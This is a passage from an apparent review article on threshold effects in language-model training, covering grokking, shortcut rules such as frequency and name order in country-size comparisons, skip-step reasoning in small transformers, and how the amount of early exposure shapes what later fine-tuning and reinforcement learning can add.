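With few lines, the graph consists of many small clusters, and most valid pairs have no path between them. At a critical density, a large part of the graph joins into one cluster. Suppose there are E entities and K properties, and each possible line is present with probability p. An entity then connects to about pK properties, and each of those connects to about pE other entities. Starting from one entity, the number of entities reached multiplies by p²EK with each round trip across the page. The cluster keeps growing only if this number is greater than 1, so the critical probability is

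p = 1/√(EK).

At that probability, the graph has about √(EK) lines, which is about 4,000 distinct pairs for 900 entities and 18,000 properties. Past this point, the largest cluster grows continuously from almost nothing, which gives a kink rather than a jump.

The theory predicts that the number of training steps before the model generalises grows with the square root of the number of descriptive properties, K. To test this, Lubana and colleagues trained models on versions of the language with different values of K, then divided the training time by √K. The later rises in the curves for matching entities with properties then lined up. The number of properties did not affect when the model learned to match subjects, verbs and objects.

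When the task was to put scrambled descriptive sentences in order, the delay grew as K^1.5. Quadrupling the number of properties would therefore multiply this delay by eight, but only double the delay before the model can match entities with properties. The researchers do not explain the exponent of 1.5, but they suggest that the model also needs time to learn a procedure for using what it has learned about the words.

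The theory is better at predicting how the delay changes than how long it is. The critical 4,000 pairs are only about 0.25% of the 1.6 million valid pairs, but the model had probably seen several percent of the valid pairs by the time it started to infer new ones, judging by the 15% that it could have scored from memory. This may be because a model needs to see a pair many times before using it to infer others.

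If the square-root rule held for mixtures, a task with four times as many properties would need only twice the share of synthetic data in a run of the same length. But the experiment used no web text, and the threshold share could rise faster if forgetting or limited capacity stops learning at low shares.

### Grokking and the critical amount of data

Researchers saw an earlier version of this problem in grokking, where a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of calculations and tested them on the rest. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. A model trained on half of this table answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly changed for 100,000 steps and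 took almost a million to become nearly perfect.

The delay grew rapidly as the training set shrank. When the training set was around 25–30% of a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing one percentage point of the data increased the time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, doubling the length of training lowers the required fraction by only about two points, and training ten times as long lowers it by six or seven. The minimum fraction therefore depends only weakly on the number of steps researchers allow, much like the biography threshold.

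However, the data fraction in grokking differs from a mixture share. It determines how many distinct problems the model sees, and training repeats those problems thousands of times with no other text between them.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that some datasets are too small for a model to learn a general rule, however long it trains. Their theory concerns models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The rule needs the same parameters whatever the size of the dataset, while memorisation needs more or larger ones as examples are added. Below a critical dataset size, memorising the training examples incurs a smaller penalty than using the rule, so training does not replace memorisation with the rule.

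The theory led the researchers to predict that a model could lose a rule it had already learned. They took a network that had generalised and continued training it on a much smaller subset of the data, and its accuracy on new problems fell. Lack of training time can't explain this drop, because the network had already learned the rule. Near the critical dataset size, they also found a network whose accuracy improved late in training but levelled off at 83%, so generalisation can be partial.

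Weight decay can't be essential to grokking, though. Power and colleagues used none in the run that took almost a million steps.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports a critical fraction of about 25% for addition and subtraction modulo a prime. Models trained on 20% of the table failed to generalise in 30,000 iterations, and the paper calls generalisation below the threshold impossible, but these runs are too short to show that. If the training time needed to generalise grows as fast as Power and colleagues measured for a different table, going from 30% of the data to 20% would multiply that time by 29 to 58.

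More usefully, they found that help from another model can lower the threshold. They first trained a teacher model on arithmetic modulo 113, then trained a student on 20% of the table for modulo 107, using the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. The student generalised quickly, so the critical fraction is not a fixed property of the task. But the student also got extra information from the teacher, so this doesn't show that 20% of the data is enough by itself.

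Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared how long models of different sizes took to memorise random answers with how long they took to learn modular division from the same amount of data. Models generalised without delay when learning the rule was faster than memorising. Larger models memorised faster, and consistent delays appeared close to, but not exactly at, the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

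A model could have enough capacity to memorise the data and still show no delay. By their fitted formula, memorising a dataset takes about 3,100 passes through the data if it would fill half of the model's capacity, and about 37 if it would fill a tenth. They also predicted that, for primes above about 168, no model size would consistently show a delay. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried had a delay in all ten runs. With enough distinct problems, a model can learn the rule before it has memorised the examples. Grokking is therefore an unlikely cause of plateaus in experiments that generate new problems throughout training.

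More data can also slow learning. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained models to fill in a 6 × 6 table of scores comparing two strings of letters. They defined the critical dataset size as the smallest that reached a given accuracy within their limit of 50,000 updates. Accuracy rose fastest at a dataset size above the critical one but below the largest they tried, and datasets larger than that needed more updates. For three-digit multiplication, the benefit of more data levelled off but did not reverse.

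So and colleagues traced part of the slowdown to accidental patterns in small samples. In one of their simpler tasks, no single input predicts the answer on average, but in a small dataset some inputs predict it slightly by chance. These weak clues help the model start learning, and they fade as the dataset grows. When the researchers added such clues on purpose, the model learned the general rule faster, even though the test data contained no clues. Irregular data shortened the delay here, as it did with the uneven biographies.

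Language models may show a milder form of grokking during ordinary training. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models with 35M to 130M parameters on web text and tested them on BLiMP's grammatical sentence pairs. They split the pairs by whether the key phrase, in either its correct or its incorrect form, had appeared word for word in the training text. On five grammar tests, accuracy reached 80% earlier on pairs whose phrase had appeared than on the other pairs. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such a large lag. But phrases that occur in web text probably also contain more common words, so some of the lag may arise because those sentences are easier, not because the model had seen the phrases before.

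## Shortcuts that persist until the signal is strong enough

A model can also fail to learn a task because it has learned a simpler rule that is sometimes right. Asked which of two countries is larger, it might pick the one that appears more often in its training data, or always pick the one mentioned last. In Chan and colleagues' country comparisons, such rules replace one another during training, and the share of synthetic data affects which one the model ends up with.

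Their models use the GPT-2 architecture, have 163M parameters, and start from random values. Each run makes two passes over a mixture of about a billion tokens, made up of OLMo-2's training text and synthetic comparisons. The researchers train with four synthetic shares between 0 and 1%, using three seeds for each. The synthetic sentences use the wording of the test questions, such as "among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is", followed by the answer. A run lasts 7,560 updates of about 262,000 tokens, and the researchers test the model every 200 updates.

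### Identifying the rule

Asking whether France or Brazil is larger is a good way to test which method a model uses. OLMo-2's full training corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, but Brazil has about 15 times the area. A model that relies on frequency picks France, and one that compares areas picks Brazil. A model that relies on position always picks the first name, or always the last, so its answer changes when the names are swapped.

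Chan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices. It estimates the probability that the model picks the first country as

σ(b + w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ count how often the two countries have appeared in training so far, v₁ and v₂ are their true areas, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant b captures position. Since each pair appears in both orders, anything that favours a particular country cancels out, and only a preference for the first or second place remains.

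To see how much the model relies on one of these rules, the researchers remove that rule's term from the regression and refit it. The drop-one accuracy is how many percentage points the regression's accuracy in predicting the model's choices falls. If it predicts 88% of them with all three terms and 70% without the area term, the drop-one accuracy of area is 18 points. This measures how well a rule explains the model's answers, whether or not they are correct.

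The drop-one accuracy of area has a ceiling because larger countries also tend to appear more often in text. The correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency is 0.62. If both logarithms are roughly normally distributed, the more frequent country is the larger one in about 71% of pairs. Frequency alone would then predict 71% of the choices of a model that always answered correctly, so the drop-one accuracy of area could not exceed about 29 points.

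The regression can detect only the rules that the researchers included. They tried a much longer list, including population and economic output, and these three fitted best. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports measuring frequency by raw mentions. In a study of 2,000 people, places, works and products, the OLMo models' judgments of popularity followed the number of mentions in training more closely than they followed Wikipedia page views, especially when the models compared two items.

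### Results at four shares

| Share of comparisons | Synthetic tokens per pass | Frequency rule | Position rule | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.01% | about 100,000 | the same | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.1% | about 1 million | the same | appears for a shorter time | appears near step 2,500 |
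| 1% | about 10 million | the same | absent | appears within 1,000 steps |

The frequency rule appears at every share, even with no synthetic data, so it must come from natural text. It peaks at the first test, after 200 updates, and may have been stronger before that. Language models in general seem to start this way. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 saved models of three architectures. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. The models' predictions reflected longer sequences as training went on.

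The share of synthetic data changes which rule the model uses at the end of the run. With little or no synthetic data, the model adopts a position rule and keeps it. At 1%, it goes straight from frequency to the correct rule, whose drop-one accuracy reaches 18 points by the end. The threshold share is therefore between 0.01% and 0.1%.

Chan and colleagues describe this as a critical density of synthetic data, but a critical number of examples would fit equally well. The model trained at a share of 0.1% had begun to learn by step 2,500, after seeing about 655,000 synthetic tokens, or some 33,000 comparisons at 20 tokens each. The whole run at 0.01% contains only about 10,000 comparisons, so it would have to be more than three times as long to reach that number. The model at 0.01% could have failed because training ended while it was still on a plateau.

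Memorised comparisons can't explain the success at 1%. In the run with 20% of the country pairs held out, the model followed the correct rule about as strongly on those pairs as on the pairs it trained on. But each country still appeared in roughly 170 other pairs, so the model may have learned a ranking of countries from the synthetic sentences without connecting it to anything it had read about their areas. The researchers did not repeat this test at 0.1%, which is closer to the threshold.

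### Evening out the frequencies

If the frequency rule arises because natural text mentions some countries more often than others, evening out those mentions should weaken it. Chan and colleagues tested this at a synthetic share of 0.1%. They selected natural passages so that all countries appeared about equally often, did the same for the synthetic comparisons, and trained models on all four combinations of even and uneven text. The most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest in the most uneven mixture and 11 times as often in the most even one.

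When the natural text was even, the frequency phase was much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the synthetic data was even too. That mixture also produced the correct rule earliest and most strongly, while the mixture with both kinds uneven produced it most weakly. The same pattern appeared when the models compared countries by economic output. For people's birth years, the synthetic data mattered more, possibly because natural text rarely mentions most of these people.

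This is direct evidence that the data causes the frequency rule, but weaker evidence that the frequency rule kept the model from learning the correct one. Synthetic data spread evenly across countries also gives the model more practice with rare ones, which should help whether or not a shortcut exists. Selecting natural text by country also changes its topics and, as the researchers point out, may mean replacing passages about American politics with ones about fruit in Madagascar.

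The frequency rule also continues to affect accuracy after the correct rule takes over. Late in training on uneven data, the model was still more accurate when the larger country was also the more common one.

### The same rules in larger models

Chan and colleagues applied the same regression to saved checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models, which had no synthetic comparisons in their training data. Models of all four sizes first used the frequency rule, then the position rule. The 1B and 7B models stayed with the position rule, while the 13B and 32B models went on to the correct rule.

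The early preference for common names doesn't seem to come from partial knowledge of size. The researchers also tested the 32B model on nine kinds of comparison, each with one version asking for the larger item and one asking for the smaller. After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the strongest predictor in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong.

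The accuracies on the country question show how much of this would be missing from an ordinary learning curve. Token counts are approximate because the four models' saved checkpoints don't line up exactly.

| Training tokens | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 62.3% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| 200 billion | 50.3% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| 300 billion | 47.4% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 68.6% |
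| 400 billion | 50.5% | 64.2% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| 500 billion | 44.5% | 63.7% | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| 700 billion | 44.3% | 61.4% | 62.1% | 82.0% |
| 1 trillion | 45.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| End of training (4–5 trillion) | 60.9% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

The 32B model's accuracy climbs from 60% to 82% between 202 and 697 billion tokens. According to the regression, the correct rule emerges at around 400 billion, but the accuracies show no distinct change at that point. A change of rule can look gradual, probably because the model doesn't change rules for every pair at once. Comparing France with Spain takes a better idea of their sizes than comparing Russia with Malta. Even at the end of training, the 32B model's answer still depended on the order of the names for about 13% of pairs.

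A model can also have similar accuracy at two points in training while using different rules, so comparing only those points can hide what it learned. The 13B model scored 66.7% after 9 billion tokens, when it was using the frequency rule, and 68.2% after a trillion, when the correct rule was emerging. In between, its accuracy fell as the position rule took over, because a pure position rule is right exactly half the time when each pair appears in both orders.

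Chan and colleagues attribute the failure of the two smaller models to limited capacity. If they are right, the models probably still had enough capacity for the facts themselves. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten fully trained models, including three from the OLMo-2 family, to compare items such as rivers, buildings and cities, and separately to give the relevant numbers, such as the length of each river. Ranking the items by a model's own numbers gave consistently better results than the model's direct answers, so the models had learned facts that they didn't fully use when making comparisons.

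The order of the two names was the strongest shortcut in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. Popularity had a smaller effect: the chance of a correct answer rose by about 10–25% when the larger item was also the better known. The 32B models used their own numbers mostly when these were accurate or far apart, while the smallest models did not use theirs even then. Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Small models seem to lack a reliable way of using the numbers within a single prediction.

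### How a shortcut weakens the pressure to learn

A model can make most of its possible gains on the country sentences without comparing any countries. If it considered all 215 countries equally likely to be the answer, the penalty would be log₂ 215, or about 7.7 bits. Once it has learned that the answer is one of the two countries just mentioned, the penalty falls to 1 bit. Knowing which of the two is larger removes only that last bit.

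This may be why the position rule is so persistent. Natural text often repeats a name that has just come up, so training on it rewards copying one of the two names but hardly ever rewards choosing the larger one. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the position rule comes from copying.

The share of synthetic data determines how often the correct rule can remove that last bit of loss. Each update contains an average of 1.3 comparisons at a share of 0.01%, 13 at 0.1% and 131 at 1%. If the average loss is 4 bits per token, the 262,000 tokens in an update have a total loss of about a million bits. At the lowest share, the correct rule could reduce this total by little more than 1 bit.

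A shortcut that is often right reduces the possible gain further. Suppose it fails in a fraction λ of the examples, and the model has learned to trust it exactly as much as it deserves. The remaining loss per answer, in bits, is

H(λ) = −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ).

Once a model has learned a shortcut, learning the real rule can reduce the loss by at most 1 bit if the shortcut is no better than a coin toss, 0.47 bits if it fails 10% of the time, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. If a model learns the real rule only once the total gain reaches some fixed amount, the threshold share of synthetic reasoning data is about 3.5 times higher with a shortcut that fails 5% of the time than with one no better than a coin toss, and about 12 times higher with one that fails 1% of the time.

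By this calculation, the frequency rule would raise the threshold by only 15%, because it fails on about 29% of country pairs and so leaves 0.87 of the original 1 bit. More practice with rare countries may therefore account for much of the benefit of even data.

A shortcut can also slow learning more than we would expect from the remaining loss. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how examples the model already gets right using a quickly learned feature contribute little to further learning. In a two-way choice, the correction from one example is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. At a probability of 99%, the correction is a fiftieth of what it is at 50%. Nearly all the correction that leads the model to learn something better therefore has to come from examples where the shortcut fails.

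*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes how a small network learns when a shortcut is available. The correct answer depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input alone helps predict it. A third input agrees with the answer in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the network learns this shortcut first. If the exceptions are rare enough, the network still gets almost all of them wrong after seeing as much data as it would have needed to learn the real rule without the shortcut.

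For a simplified version with a single neuron, they derive how fast the real rule grows once the network relies on the shortcut. The rate is

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ),

which is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. If the real rule starts at a strength of 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of time in the first case and 59 in the second. In simulations of the full network with enough exceptions, some neurons eventually learned the real rule while others kept the shortcut. The lasting preference for common countries could have a similar origin.

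When λ is zero, training on the task does not favor the real rule over the shortcut, whatever the task's share of the mixture. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied such a case. Its models turned statements into questions, and in every training question, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the right result. That rule fails on "The dog that can bark will sleep", which it turns into "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "will".

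All 50 runs learned the wrong rule when the training data contained only questions. Adding plain statements for the model to copy made no difference if none of them had a clause inside the subject, like "that can bark". When all the added statements had such a clause, most runs learned the correct rule. The kind of statements added made the difference, since the amount of practice on the task didn't change.

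When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, results varied between runs. With 10% of the simpler kind, almost all the runs that stabilized scored near 0% or 100% on new questions where the two rules give different answers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split across 80 seeds with 10% of the more complex kind, the share at which average accuracy began to rise.

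### Skipping the written steps

The easier rule can also be the one researchers want. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on two million arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around after 96. Each problem includes one written step, such as 5 × 8 − 3 → 40 − 3 → 37. The model can get the final answer by doing one operation on the written step, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning, or two operations on the original question, which they call skip-step reasoning.

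They made the two routes unequally reliable by corrupting some of the data. In one fraction of the examples, they replaced one of the two numbers being multiplied in the question with a random number, and in another fraction they did the same to the 40 in the written step. The final answer always came from the original numbers. To find out which route a trained model used, they changed the number in its written step and checked whether its answer changed.

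With 1% noise in the questions and 10% in the steps, the model first relied on the written step and was right about 90% of the time. Later it switched to the question and reached about 99%. In between, it learned to compare the two, and when they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers. Neither accuracy nor loss fully showed this change, because accuracy stayed flat and loss kept falling while the model became less certain of its answers.

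The model switches because relying on the question gives a lower loss. A model that relies on the written step and accounts for how often that step is wrong has a loss of about 1.1 bits per answer, compared with about 0.15 bits for one that relies on the question. When the noise levels were swapped, the model kept relying on the written step until training ended. With 10% noise in both places, it remained in the intermediate state.

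At each level of question noise, the trained models almost always followed the written step until step noise passed a certain level, then increasingly ignored it. That level was higher than the question noise, so models kept using the easier rule even when the harder one would have given a slightly lower loss. When the first step was harder, with two operations instead of one, models tolerated more noise before they switched, but that version also used a different modulus.

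These thresholds are proportions of corrupted examples, not the task's share of a mixture. But the experiment tests the same idea, that a model abandons an easy rule only when that rule causes enough error. The noise level alone didn't determine the outcome. Longer training generally moved models towards skipping the step, and a five-layer model switched much faster than a three-layer one. When Wang and colleagues generated three training sets in the same way from different random seeds, the models changed rules at different times, and some ended training with different rules.

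## How early exposure decides what later training can add

Most of the curves so far measure a model at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of next-token training, but developers usually train the model further. A small share of synthetic data can leave accuracy at chance after pretraining and still affect what the model learns next.

Two common kinds of later training are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The dataset is much smaller than the pretraining corpus, and developers choose it for its quality or for a particular kind of task. In reinforcement learning, as in the SynLogic experiments, a model can only build on correct answers that it already produces occasionally.

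A model that solves a problem on one attempt in 100 scores 1% on an ordinary test, which is hard to tell from zero. But in 128 attempts, it has a 72% chance of getting at least one correct answer. The rate of success in at least one of k attempts is called pass@k. It can reveal abilities that ordinary accuracy misses, but *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many attempts also produce lucky correct answers when a question has few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing would score almost 100% at pass@128.

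### A threshold in what reinforcement learning can use

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied how much data from an unfamiliar setting a model was trained on before reinforcement learning. Their generator creates a graph in which each quantity is calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The number of operations sets the difficulty. The generator then turns the graph into a word problem about animals in zoos or teachers in schools, so the same arithmetic can appear in both settings.

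The researchers trained 100M-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. Most of the text was zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up between 0 and 10%, and each had only two operations. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems, half zoo and half school, with 2 to 20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely.

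| School problems in pretraining | Tokens of school problems | Reinforcement learning on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fails |
| 0.1% | 10 million | fails |
| 1% | 100 million | works, even with 20 operations |
| 10% | 1 billion | works, even with 20 operations |

The threshold share is therefore between 0.1% and 1%. Above it, pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The experiment tested only four shares, so it can't show whether the change is abrupt.

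At 0.1%, the average reward stayed between about 0.3 and 0.4 throughout reinforcement learning. It was around 0.7 in a related run with only zoo problems. Half the problems in this run were school problems, so a model that did equally well on zoo problems but got no reward on school problems would average about 0.35. The model was probably getting almost no reward on school problems.

An accuracy curve for the pretrained models could easily fail to show this threshold. Before reinforcement learning, the models at 0.1% and 1% would probably both have scored near zero on school problems with 20 operations but differed on those with two. Whether the curve looks flat depends on whether the test covers the simple skill or only the combinations that later training builds from it.

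The threshold also depends on what the early examples contain. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining but had 2 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved performance on school problems even when it included none of them. When two-operation school problems instead made up 1% of pretraining, the model also needed enough school problems in reinforcement learning to improve. A share of up to 1% of the reinforcement learning data had little effect, while 10% raised pass@128 by more than 76 points.

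Gains changed more smoothly when the pretraining mixture varied in difficulty than when it varied in setting. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of problems near the pretraining maximum of 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. Pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 5.9 points at a share of 0.1%, 10.4 at 5%, 22.1 at 20%, 18.0 at 33% and 25.8 at 50%. Even the model trained on the fewest hard problems had already learned the operations and the wording, which may be why there was no threshold.

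Developers can also make up for some missing exposure with mid-training, which is further next-token training on a narrower selection of data. With equal compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, but with more compute, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on these problems.

### Why reinforcement learning needs simple examples

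Zhang and colleagues took a model trained on problems with up to 10 operations and applied reinforcement learning on problems with 17 to 20. Its reward stayed at zero, and it had no correct answers to learn from.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that a model can also fail to learn even when half of its answers are right. In their task, the model gets the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and a starting point on one of them. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if it reaches the end of the chain it started on and 0 otherwise, whatever route it took.

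The proof assumes that a fraction c of the problems used in reinforcement learning start within some fixed number of steps of the end, however long the chains are. A simplified one-layer transformer then learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every point, in a time that grows no faster than n²/(cε²). It also succeeds from starting points farther from the end than any in training. The proof requires all the other problems to start far from the end, but in experiments the model also learned when some started in between.

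If every problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

Suppose the model jumps to an unrelated point on 10% of its steps. After a jump, by symmetry, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so its expected reward is 1/2 whether it tends to step forward or backward. That tendency affects the reward only in attempts that reach the end without a jump, which are at most 59% of attempts when the end is five steps away and 0.003% when it is 100 steps away. The gradient measures how much the expected reward changes when the parameters change slightly, so it shrinks with distance in the same way. Short problems provide a gradient large enough to learn from, and the habit of stepping forward works at any distance.

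The theorem sets no minimum for c, but halving c doubles the bound on training time. In a run of fixed length, this could produce a threshold share, as any other delay could.

The theorem represents pretraining by assuming that the model starts with a slight preference for stepping forward rather than backward. On very long chains, models with and without this preference both score about 50%, so a test on such chains would miss a difference that reinforcement learning could amplify. However, the theorem doesn't cover models without the preference.

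Ran-Milo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. After training on only the hardest problems, at complexity 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that complexity. It solved 96.2% after training on an even mix from 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mix from 1 to 10, even though that mix had no problems as hard as the test. Training on only the hardest problems still did far better than the complete failure that the theorem predicts for very long chains.

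Poor coverage in pretraining can also make the gradient too large. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) studies a model that estimates an unknown set of numbers and corrects its estimate over k steps. In each direction in the data, every step multiplies the error by ρ, which is roughly the strength of the new task's data divided by the strength of the pretraining data. The error shrinks if ρ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

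The sharpness of the loss, which limits how large a training update can safely be, grows as k²ρ^(2k−2). With three steps (k = 3), raising ρ from 0.5 to 5 means that updates must be 10,000 times smaller. Balanced pretraining data keeps ρ low in every direction. The theory covers a much simplified version of reinforcement learning, with no sampling of answers. In it, the pretrained model's error on the new task already depends on ρ, so the difference is visible before later training begins.

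### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested the effect of early exposure in much larger models. They trained four models with 8B parameters on a trillion tokens each. One had no added reasoning data, and the other three devoted 20% of their training to it, using different collections:

- A large, varied collection of 336 billion tokens, of which 56% was maths, 17% code and the rest science and general reasoning. Answers averaged about 550 tokens.
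- A small collection of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples, mostly maths, with worked solutions averaging more than 10,000 tokens.
- Both collections combined.

The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the small collection. The scores below are averages over several tests, and are lower after fine-tuning because the researchers added harder tests at that stage.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
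|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% |
| Small collection | 55.0% | 37.3% |
| Large collection | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% |

Early reasoning data gave a lead of 9.3 points when the results were also averaged over different fine-tuning datasets. Two of the models were trained further with reinforcement learning. The one with both collections reached 56.7%, compared with 37.9% for the one with neither.

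The early advantage lasted through the later stages, but scores on matching tests don't clearly support Akter and colleagues' conclusion that it grew at each one. On the four tests they used at all three stages, the lead of the model with both collections rose from 16 to 17 to 19 points. On the eight tests they used both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, it fell from 21 to 19.

In the last two rows of the table, adding the small collection to the large one made no difference to the average after pretraining but raised the average after fine-tuning by 4.3 points. If the researchers sampled the two in proportion to their size, the small collection made up only about 0.7% of pretraining. The change of tests between stages doesn't explain the gain. On the four tests common to both stages, the model with both collections scored 1.5 points lower than the model with only the large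 one before fine-tuning and 2.4 points higher afterwards.

Despite the equal averages, the model with both collections was already about 3 points worse at maths and 3 points better at code before fine-tuning. It had also already trained on the fine-tuning examples, so part of its gain may come from training on them again.

Akter's team also tested whether the model with no early reasoning data could catch up. Doubling its fine-tuning data brought it to 34.0%, still below the other three models. But the models didn't get equal amounts of reasoning data. The other three had about 200 billion tokens of it in pretraining, while the doubled fine-tuning set had 9.6 million examples, or about 96 billion tokens if each was 10,000 tokens long.

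The best share of reasoning data could also change after fine-tuning. In the earlier sweep over the share of worked maths problems, loss was lowest at 20%, but the models were tested only after pretraining, not after fine-tuning.

### Models that match and then diverge

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, give cleaner evidence of a hidden difference, although it concerns refusals of harmful requests. They made six copies of a 1B-parameter OLMo-2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages or discussions of unsafe answers. All six then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, they scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

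The researchers next trained the copies on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for general helpfulness. This lowered the rate at which the models refused harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web-text copy but only 24.0 in the safety-text copy. The safety text had left an effect that did not show up in the earlier tests.

This protection shrank gradually as the share of safety text fell. It was 9.1 points when safety text made up about 1% of the preceding training, 3.0 at 0.1% and 0.5 at 0.01%, though the 3.0-point figure is within the variation between runs. Refusals also fell less when the safety text came last, by 21 points on average over three tests, compared with 36 when other text followed it. A hidden effect can therefore depend on when the data appears in training as well as on how much of it there is.

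Similar-looking models can also differ by chance. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on geometric relations, such as distances, between 5,175 cities, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned the models on a new task about angles, using cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested them on combinations of the two groups.

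Pretraining loss differed by no more than 5% across the models, but accuracy on the combined groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Poor models generalised better after fine-tuning when the researchers trained them to match a good model's internal representations, but not when they trained them to match its outputs. In a study with one model per mixture, such as the front-loading experiment, a lucky seed could therefore look like an effect of the data. This is a bigger concern for that experiment's 4-point latent effect than for its 20-point lead.

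### When a flat stretch hides nothing useful

In another experiment, Yang and Park pretrained models without any statement connecting a city in the Americas with one elsewhere. They then trained the models on the missing relations, across all seven pretraining tasks, before testing the angle task. None of the 25 runs scored above the range they had set for models that fail to generalise. Making the models match the representations of a model that had seen both groups of cities together helped, so they were capable of the task, but ordinary later training was not enough.

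Reinforcement learning has shown similar limits in other experiments. In a controlled arithmetic task, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it selected and improved strategies the model already had but did not teach the model to combine steps from scratch. The 7B SynLogic model still scored zero on eight kinds of puzzle after reinforcement learning. These failures show only that the model had learned too little for reinforcement learning to use, not that it had learned nothing. The model trained with 0.1% school problems, for example, had read 10 million tokens of them and presumably knew much of their vocabulary.

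Loss can sometimes show whether a model is improving while its accuracy stays flat. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that chess models' pretraining loss predicted their performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A 1B-parameter maths model showed the same pattern. In Yang and Park's experiment, by contrast, loss explained only 17% of the variation in generalisation, probably because their models all had the same amount of training, while the chess and maths comparisons covered models with different amounts.

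The speed of later learning can also help test whether a model stored facts during earlier training. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that models learned facts fastest in fine-tuning when they already had some knowledge of them that didn't reliably show in their ordinary answers. Researchers could fine-tune the 70M model that was still at chance after 200 exposures to each biography on those same biographies, and compare its learning speed with that of a model that had never seen them. If limited capacity had kept the first model from storing anything about these people, it should learn the facts no faster than the second.

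## Whether these curves are phase transitions

A steep accuracy curve can result from the scoring rule, the spacing of the runs, the axis used for the plot, or the method of averaging, even without a phase transition. Researchers have to rule out those causes before the comparison with physics means much.

### Scores that steepen smooth progress

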